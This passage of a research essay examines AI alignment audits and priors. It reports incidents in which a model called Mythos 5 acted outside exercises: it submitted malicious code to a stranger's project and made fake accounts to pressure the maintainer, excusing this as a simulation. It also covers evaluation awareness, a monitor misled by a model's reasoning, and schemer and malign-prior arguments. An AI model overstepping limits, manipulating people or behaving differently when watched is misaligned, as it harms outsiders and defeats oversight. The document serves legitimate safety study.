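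The investigators also paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it had committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. That fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero by the time it published the package, although evidence that its surroundings were real had kept accumulating. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when it was promised that no operator would read the answer, compared with 13% without the promise. At least some of its answers therefore depended on something other than the evidence about its surroundings.

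The model's internal activity was weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The investigators used a tool that describes a network's internal activity in a paragraph of ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the tool's description contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tool's descriptions can include made-up details.

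The investigators did not find a cause in the training data. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes and did not become more common during training. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning that it was in a simulation. These were mostly computer-use tasks with fake websites, and some of the tasks had no working solution. The model's assumption was true in those episodes, so they could not have taught it what to do when the assumption was false. The assumption could plausibly have gone untested in this way, but the investigators did not show that this explains the incident.

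### Changing the belief and replaying the run

If an assumption causes an action, changing only the assumption should change the action. Anthropic tested this by returning to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, editing the latest evidence, and letting the model continue many times. When the edits added technical signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

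If the model acted only when it believed the target was simulated, the edit should have cut the rate of such actions from 45% of replays to roughly 6%. Before the edit, the model raised no doubt in 89% of replays, so it would have acted in about half of those. After the edit, it raised no doubt in only 12% of replays, and acting in the same proportion of those would give a rate of about 6%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a longer version of the test after an incident of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general release models were off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project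 and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, made use of the way models handle long tasks. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The replay had four steps:

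1. Take the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, and replace misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones.
2. Add between 0 and 16 clarifications, which indicate or state that the maintainer is a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet is real.
3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying all the responses so that nothing reaches the real internet.
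4. Separately, ask the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it is within the scope of the task.

The researchers ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. After about four clarifications on average, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. That would happen less than 5% of the time if the true rate were below about 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

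The same gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models in the main comparison, but it depended partly on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. An auditor who relies on interviews should therefore ask in several ways, and should treat the answers as separate behaviour that may not match what the model does during a task.

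### What the replay can and cannot separate

On the simplest reading, Mythos 5 would have attacked whether or not it took the maintainer for a real person. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated support this reading. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification. In the most common, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants have the same file, so it is about equally likely to be there whether the maintainer is a person or an AI agent. All the invalid justifications pointed towards a simulation, whereas careless mistakes would probably have pointed both ways.

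Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesise that training may favour models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they had no access to the details of training. A model's belief that it is in a simulation would then come partly from its drive to finish. Correcting that belief would not remove the drive, and the model could find another excuse.

The replay doesn't fully establish that interpretation, because the experimenters could change the text the model saw but couldn't hold its beliefs constant. When they asked about the maintainer after every turn of the runs with 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 answered "simulated" more often as the task went on, so the belief they had changed was gradually returning. A model that accepts a correction when asked but loses it while working might still be acting on the old assumption.

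The summary was not neutral either, because it described an attack that was already well under way, and models tend to continue what they have been doing. Anthropic measured this tendency in replays of its own incident by inserting a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the harmful step, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. In AISI's replay, the clarifications came at the start of a run of up to 50 turns, so they may have lost some of their effect in the same way.

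Position and momentum may also explain why one of Anthropic's interventions worked. The investigators added a line to the latest output stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The line was unambiguous and recent, and it came before the model had committed to the plan. AISI's clarifications were less recent and came after the model had committed to its plan, but the incidents also differed in other ways.

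Replays of the other incidents show that the assumption that matters varies between models:

| Model | What the researchers changed | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, package incident | Technical signs that the internet was real | No significant change |
| Mythos 5, package incident | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
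| Mythos 5, AISI incident | 16 clarifications about the maintainer and the internet | Attack continued in 25 of 25 runs |
| Mythos 5, AISI incident | The same, with an instruction not to attack | Attack continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Backed off in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Engaged the target in 67% of replays, down from 69% |
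| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Engaged the target in 23% of replays, mostly just reading |

Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company. It assumed that it had permission because the company was reachable from the exercise network and had almost the same name as the fictional target. Its behavior therefore changed in response to evidence about permission, but not in response to more evidence that the company was real. An auditor who had tested only the assumption about whether the company was real would have concluded that the model's assumptions about its situation did not affect its behavior.

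The research model is the clearest case in which the belief seems to have controlled the model's behavior. But the researchers wrote the statement directly into its reasoning, a stronger intervention than giving it evidence to interpret. Once its reasoning contains the statement that its target is real, the model may stop partly because continuing would be inconsistent with that text. To separate the effect of the belief from that of the wording, an auditor could also insert equally forceful statements about an irrelevant subject. Anthropic used a neutral statement as a control, and the model backed off in 14% of those replays.

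### When the model suspects a test

A model's belief that it is in a simulation can distort an audit in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no harm to follow, so the audit overstates how often it would attack in real use. A model that thinks somebody is testing its alignment may behave well for that reason, so the audit understates how often it would attack. Both beliefs are usually correct during an audit, and better models are likely to hold them more often.

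Järviniemi and colleagues met both problems when they extended their study to 100 simulated scenarios and eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. These newer models were also much more likely to identify the exercise as an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the drop came from better alignment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly reasoned that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

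A low attack rate in an audit can hide a much higher rate in real use. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognizes 95% of staged scenarios and behaves perfectly in them, but attacks in 20% of the situations it takes to be real. It will attack in 1% of staged runs, as would a model that attacks 1% of the time everywhere. The likelihood ratio between the two models is therefore 1, and adding more scenarios of the same quality won't change it.

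The auditor could look only at runs in which the model showed no suspicion. With 300 runs, that leaves about 15. If none of them contained an attack, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the attack rate in such runs is below about 18%. The method also assumes that a model writes down its suspicions. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but it identified one in 45% of its answers when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the rate of suspicion during the task could lie anywhere between those two figures.

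The same difficulty arises outside cybersecurity. When UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research, it saw no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7, but it could not rule out that evaluation awareness had changed their behavior.

Simulated replications have a particular weakness for studying how a model acts on a false belief. Anthropic rebuilt the capture-the-flag situation with a simulated internet and found severely harmful actions in 82% of Mythos 5's runs, 31% of Opus 5's and 33% of Mythos 5.1's. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated either the surroundings or the people in them as fake. That belief was false in the original incidents but true in the simulation, so the test can't show how often a model would mistake a real system for a fake one, which is what matters for safety.

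Misbehaviour in simulations still matters. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting it as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Models have reasoned the same way about real systems, as the incidents showed, and OpenAI has found reasoning of this kind in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. If a model behaves well only when it judges the consequences to be real, it may cause harm whenever it mistakes a real system for a simulation.

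Anthropic audited Mythos 5 before releasing it but received no warning of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added one, which helps with this assumption, but it is still unclear which others its tests miss.

A model's assumptions can also mislead whoever reads its reasoning. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, itself a language model, over the record of the package incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions, instructions and responses, the monitor flagged about half. Auditors can make the same comparison by judging each record with and without the model's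 explanations and investigating the cases where the verdicts differ.

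## Replace the hidden prior with one that people can inspect

Audits look for bad assumptions after training has produced them. Designers could instead choose the assumptions before training and write them in a form that people can read. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that safety may depend on doing this and proposed a method.

Christiano first notes that nobody would endorse the prior a network uses. A network may learn whichever function fits the data with the smallest parameters, or whichever one gradient descent finds most easily. Neither criterion has much to do with what a careful person would believe after studying the same data. A very broad prior can eventually correct poor initial assumptions, but with limited data it may predict best by an indirect method.

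Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates this with an invented programming language. It works like Python, except that programmers must type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. A 1,000-letter Python program would take 10,000 letters in this language. But the language keeps Python's exec command, which runs quoted text as ordinary Python. Typing exec takes 40 letters, so the same program could be written in 1,040 by putting it in quotation marks after exec. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is therefore to pass ordinary Python to exec. If the invented language had safety features that Python lacked, programs written this way would bypass them.

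In the same way, a poor prior may put most of its weight on a hypothesis that contains a better prior. Such a hypothesis would be a reasoner that considers possible explanations, discards the implausible ones and predicts from the rest. Christiano expects the simplest good reasoners to have goals, and he worries about two kinds. A reasoner whose goal is to give answers that people will accept predicts well wherever people can check, but may mislead them elsewhere. A reasoner with an unrelated goal may also predict well while this serves its goal, and stop when nobody can check.

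The second kind of reasoner is a schemer. Christiano argues that training could favour a schemer because it predicts better than the alternatives, and this argument doesn't depend on counting schemers. He considers the problem a major obstacle in theory but thinks it is unclear how serious it is in practice.

### The malign universal prior

The most detailed version of the argument concerns Solomonoff induction, which weights every program by its length. In outline, it runs:

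1. The prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a short program that simulates a whole universe can have substantial weight.
2. Some simulated universes contain intelligent beings. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough to specify such a universe.
3. Some of these beings realize that their universe contributes to predictions made elsewhere, and want to influence decisions that rely on those predictions.
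4. They arrange for their universe to output accurate predictions until an important decision comes up, and then output whatever serves their interests.
5. If their program is shorter than the honest alternatives, they control most of the prediction.

The last step depends on a comparison that nobody has been able to calculate. Suppose people use Solomonoff induction to predict what a camera will record. An honest program might simulate our universe, but it must also specify where the camera is, which takes many bits. The simulated beings can save some of those bits because they only care about predictions that affect important decisions. Xu guesses that they could ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in a thousand decisions, which would save 30 to 40 bits.

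Suppose they save 40 bits, but specifying their own universe and how to read its output takes an extra 30. Their program is then 10 bits shorter than the honest one, so it starts with about 1,000 times the weight. If the specification takes an extra 50 bits instead, the honest program starts with about 1,000 times the weight of theirs.

One objection is that a program that predicts accurately and then cheats must be longer than one that never cheats. Xu replies that the cheating needs no extra code, because the program specifies only a universe, and the beings who evolve there decide when to cheat. This answers the objection if a short program can specify a universe with such beings.

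Beings with different aims might also cancel each other out. Xu replies that the simplest universe could outweigh the others, since each extra bit halves a program's weight, or that 100 universes with equal weight could each try to influence a given decision with a probability of 1%. The first reply is more convincing because the second would require an agreement between beings who can't communicate.

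In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist raises a harder problem. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such an approximation would favour fast programs. The beings' program is very slow because it has to simulate a universe before it predicts anything, so they would have little influence over the approximation.

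A commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will make the government trust them without simulating it. Nostalgebraist answered that approximations are unreliable here because the beings are trying to predict a prior that already includes their own attempts to influence it, so a small error could change the result completely.

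*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that the self-reference is at least consistent by proving that there can be a universal predictor whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents that use that same predictor. But the proof gives those worlds access to an oracle that supplies the predictor's forecasts, so it doesn't show that beings in an ordinary computable universe could work out what to output.

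Cole Wyeth originally rejected the argument for a different reason. He reasoned that if a sound predictor assigns high probability to being in a simulation, people should presumably believe they are probably in one too, and nobody has tricked the predictor. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why he now takes the argument more seriously. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. It therefore gives a low prior probability to its observations coming from a sensor attached to a reasoner instead of from a random dust cloud. A hypothesis about beings who seek out reasoners explains this with little added complexity.

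Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, because the argument works only if the beings live in a simple universe that produces intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power, and care a great deal about influencing other universes. In the comments, one reader argued that a version of the prior limited to programs of bounded length and running time would still have a small total error. Another replied that a malign reasoner could stay within that total and choose when to make its errors. The reply is correct, because a bound on total error doesn't limit the error on any single prediction.

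The same worry can arise without Solomonoff induction. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an oracle that people consult about whether to go to war. It reasons that simulations of such moments probably outnumber real ones, so it gives the answer that the most likely simulators would reward. Matolcsi thinks the people's main mistake was to ask for a probability without weighting it by the stakes. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated decisions for every real one, but the real one affects a billion times as much as each simulated one. The oracle is then 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, but the real decision still has a million times as much at stake as all the simulated ones combined. He says that this probably doesn't matter in the medium term.

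These objections apply less clearly to neural networks. A network can't simulate a universe, but Christiano's more general argument requires only that the network learn a reasoner that predicts better than the alternatives. Nobody has measured how often training produces such a reasoner.

### Search for a hypothesis that people can read

Christiano proposed to remove the advantage of such a reasoner by giving the whole system a better prior from the start. He called the method learning the prior, and it later became known as imitative generalization. It uses a written hypothesis, Z, which might contain background facts, rules of thumb and instructions for interpreting the data. There is a set of old examples with known answers, and a set of new questions that may be of a different kind. The method has five steps:

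1. People judge how plausible various versions of Z are before seeing the data.
2. People take a version of Z as given, look at one old example at a time, and judge how probable each answer is. They never have to study the whole dataset.
3. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, and a search uses them to find the Z with the highest score.
4. People use that Z to answer a random sample of the new questions.
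5. Another model learns to imitate their answers, and answers the rest of the new questions.

The score is Bayes' rule in logarithms:

score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all old examples

Here x is an example and y its known answer. The first term measures how plausible people find Z, and the second measures how well people can predict the old answers using Z. In ordinary training, a network's hidden prior determines how it extends what it learned from the old examples to the new questions. In this method, people use Z to answer new questions, so the final model only has to generalize from some of these questions to others drawn from the same source.

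The second term also distinguishes the method from rewarding a model for accurate predictions and plausible explanations, because Z scores well only if people who use it can predict the answers themselves. A model rewarded for accuracy and plausibility could score well on both with an explanation unrelated to how it makes its predictions.

### Huskies without snow

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, illustrated it with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in the labelled photographs are on snow, but some of the new ones are on grass. Two versions of Z fit the labelled photographs:

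- **Snow:** a photograph shows a husky if the bottom half is mostly white.
- **Wolf-like:** a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

Suppose there are 200 labelled photographs, half of them of huskies, and no other dog is on snow. People using the snow rule give each correct label a probability of 0.99. People using the wolf-like rule give it 0.98, because judging a dog's appearance is harder than noticing snow. Suppose also that the network's prior favours the snow rule by 16 to 1, whereas people favour the wolf-like rule by 1,024 to 1. In bits, the scores are:

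| Rule | Fit to 200 labels | Network's prior | Score with network's prior | Human prior | Score with human prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | −2.9 | −3 | **−5.9** | −14 | −16.9 |
| Wolf-like | −5.8 | −7 | −12.8 | −4 | **−9.8** |

The network's prior gives odds of about 120 to 1 for the snow rule, while the human prior gives odds of about 130 to 1 for the wolf-like rule. People who use the wolf-like rule will recognize a husky on grass. They can choose this rule even if they have never seen a husky, because they know that a breed's name describes the dog and not the ground it stands on.

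Even with a prior that people can inspect, the system still needs examples that separate the hypotheses. The snow rule fits each label about 0.015 bits better, so it would overcome the human preference after about 680 photographs. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would then make the system choose the wrong rule. A single labelled husky on grass would help much more. If the snow rule gave that label a probability of 0.01, the photograph would count 6.6 bits against the rule.

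### Can anyone read and judge Z?

Six lines of text might be enough to describe a few breeds, but not everything a large network knows. Christiano suggested that another model could hold a very long Z and produce the relevant parts on request. People could then examine Z through debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. He later came to expect that Z would need to be about as large as the network's parameters. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, also thought Z would probably end up being the weights of a network.

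Z could then be a network with notes explaining what each part does. But a note might call a snow detector a "husky detector", and Z would still predict the labelled photographs just as well. To catch the error, people would have to notice that the part responds to snow and ignores ears and fur, so the method would depend on the same ability to interpret networks that auditors already lack.

People would also need to judge the probability that everything in Z is true. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%. Most real statements aren't independent, so the probability also depends on how the truth of each statement affects the chances of the others, and a person can consider only a few statements at once.

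Checking statements in small groups isn't enough, as a four-sided die can show. Compare these two sets of claims about one roll:

| Set | First claim | Second claim | Third claim | Chance that any given pair is true | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 or 3 | It is 2 or 3 | 25% | 0% |
| B | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 or 3 | It is 1 | 25% | 25% |

A judge who checked every pair would find no difference between the sets, although the claims in set A can't all be true. Checking all three claims together reveals the contradiction here, but larger sets can contain contradictions that don't show up in any three claims. Irving and others hoped to find out which patterns of dependence allow these hidden contradictions, so that a debate could exclude them or guarantee a short rebuttal.

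Human priors also have faults. People often give inconsistent probabilities, and they are bad at judging even fairly simple claims without evidence. The method can make this easier by asking only whether a change makes Z more or less plausible, but that doesn't justify the answers. The preference for the wolf-like rule rests on views about how breeds and names work, and those views rest on further assumptions. But people can read the preference, dispute it and repeat the calculation with different odds.

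The models that imitate people bring back some of the hidden bias. As the search tries stranger versions of Z, it may find one that the imitating model rates highly but a person would reject. So the designers have to keep collecting human judgements on the versions the search is currently trying.

Rare failures are harder to prevent. Suppose the final model learns from 1,000 answers and then answers 10,000 more questions from the same source. If it gives a catastrophic answer at random to one question in 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of making no such error on the first 1,000 questions and about a 63% chance of making at least one on the next 10,000. Imitation can make answers good on average, but a scheming model needs only one opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Christiano accepts that designers would need other methods to prevent failures this rare, and he offered the proposal as a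 research direction, not a finished method.

### Writing the training data instead

Developers can influence a language model's prior more directly by changing its pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) define an "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a pretrained model draws on when it plays a given persona. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the text about AI. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from text with most discussion of AI removed. For each of the other two, they added invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, amounting to about 1% of the ordinary text. The AI systems chose aligned actions in the documents for one model and misaligned actions in those for the other.

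The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two sets of questions, each question with one aligned and one misaligned option. The first set came from articles, and the researchers had written documents about situations like the ones in it. They had written none for the second set, which came from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
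|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI also changed answers about situations they didn't cover. All four models were then trained in the same way to act as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained with these documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so developers could try the method on an existing model.

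This is good evidence that pretraining text affects the prior, but only for choices between two written options. The reported error bars cover variation in question wording and order, not variation between training runs.

Anyone with the added documents can inspect them, at least in samples. There are about 7.5 million documents about aligned AI, so one person reading a document a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 40 years to read them all. But a reader can't tell from the documents what the model learned from them. After the further training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Somebody who had read only the documents would probably have predicted the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. The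 method makes part of the prior's source easier to inspect, but the new prior is no easier to inspect than the old one.

Developers can also change the format of fine-tuning data, which may matter as well as the content. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares long documents, such as institutional reports, with question-and-answer pairs that have similar content. Its hypothesis is that training on documents generalizes better because a network has to extract more general concepts to learn from them, whereas it can quickly learn question-and-answer pairs as patterns tied to one context.

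Betley and colleagues tested a different kind of framing in their insecure-code experiments. Presenting the code as course material largely prevented broad misalignment. This framing changes the likelihood but not the pretrained prior. Suppose a model's prior odds are 20 to 1 for a malicious programmer over a helpful teacher. If a request for course material makes the examples 100 times as probable from the teacher as from the programmer, the odds become 5 to 1 for the teacher. If the prior odds were 2,000 to 1, the same framing would still leave the malicious programmer ahead by 20 to 1.

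Whether the framing in the training data works depends on prior odds that people can't read, even though they can read the framing itself. Those odds may be why the course-material framing failed in Nadaf's runs, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. Developers who rely on framing therefore have to test it again on each new model, using questions from outside the training subject.
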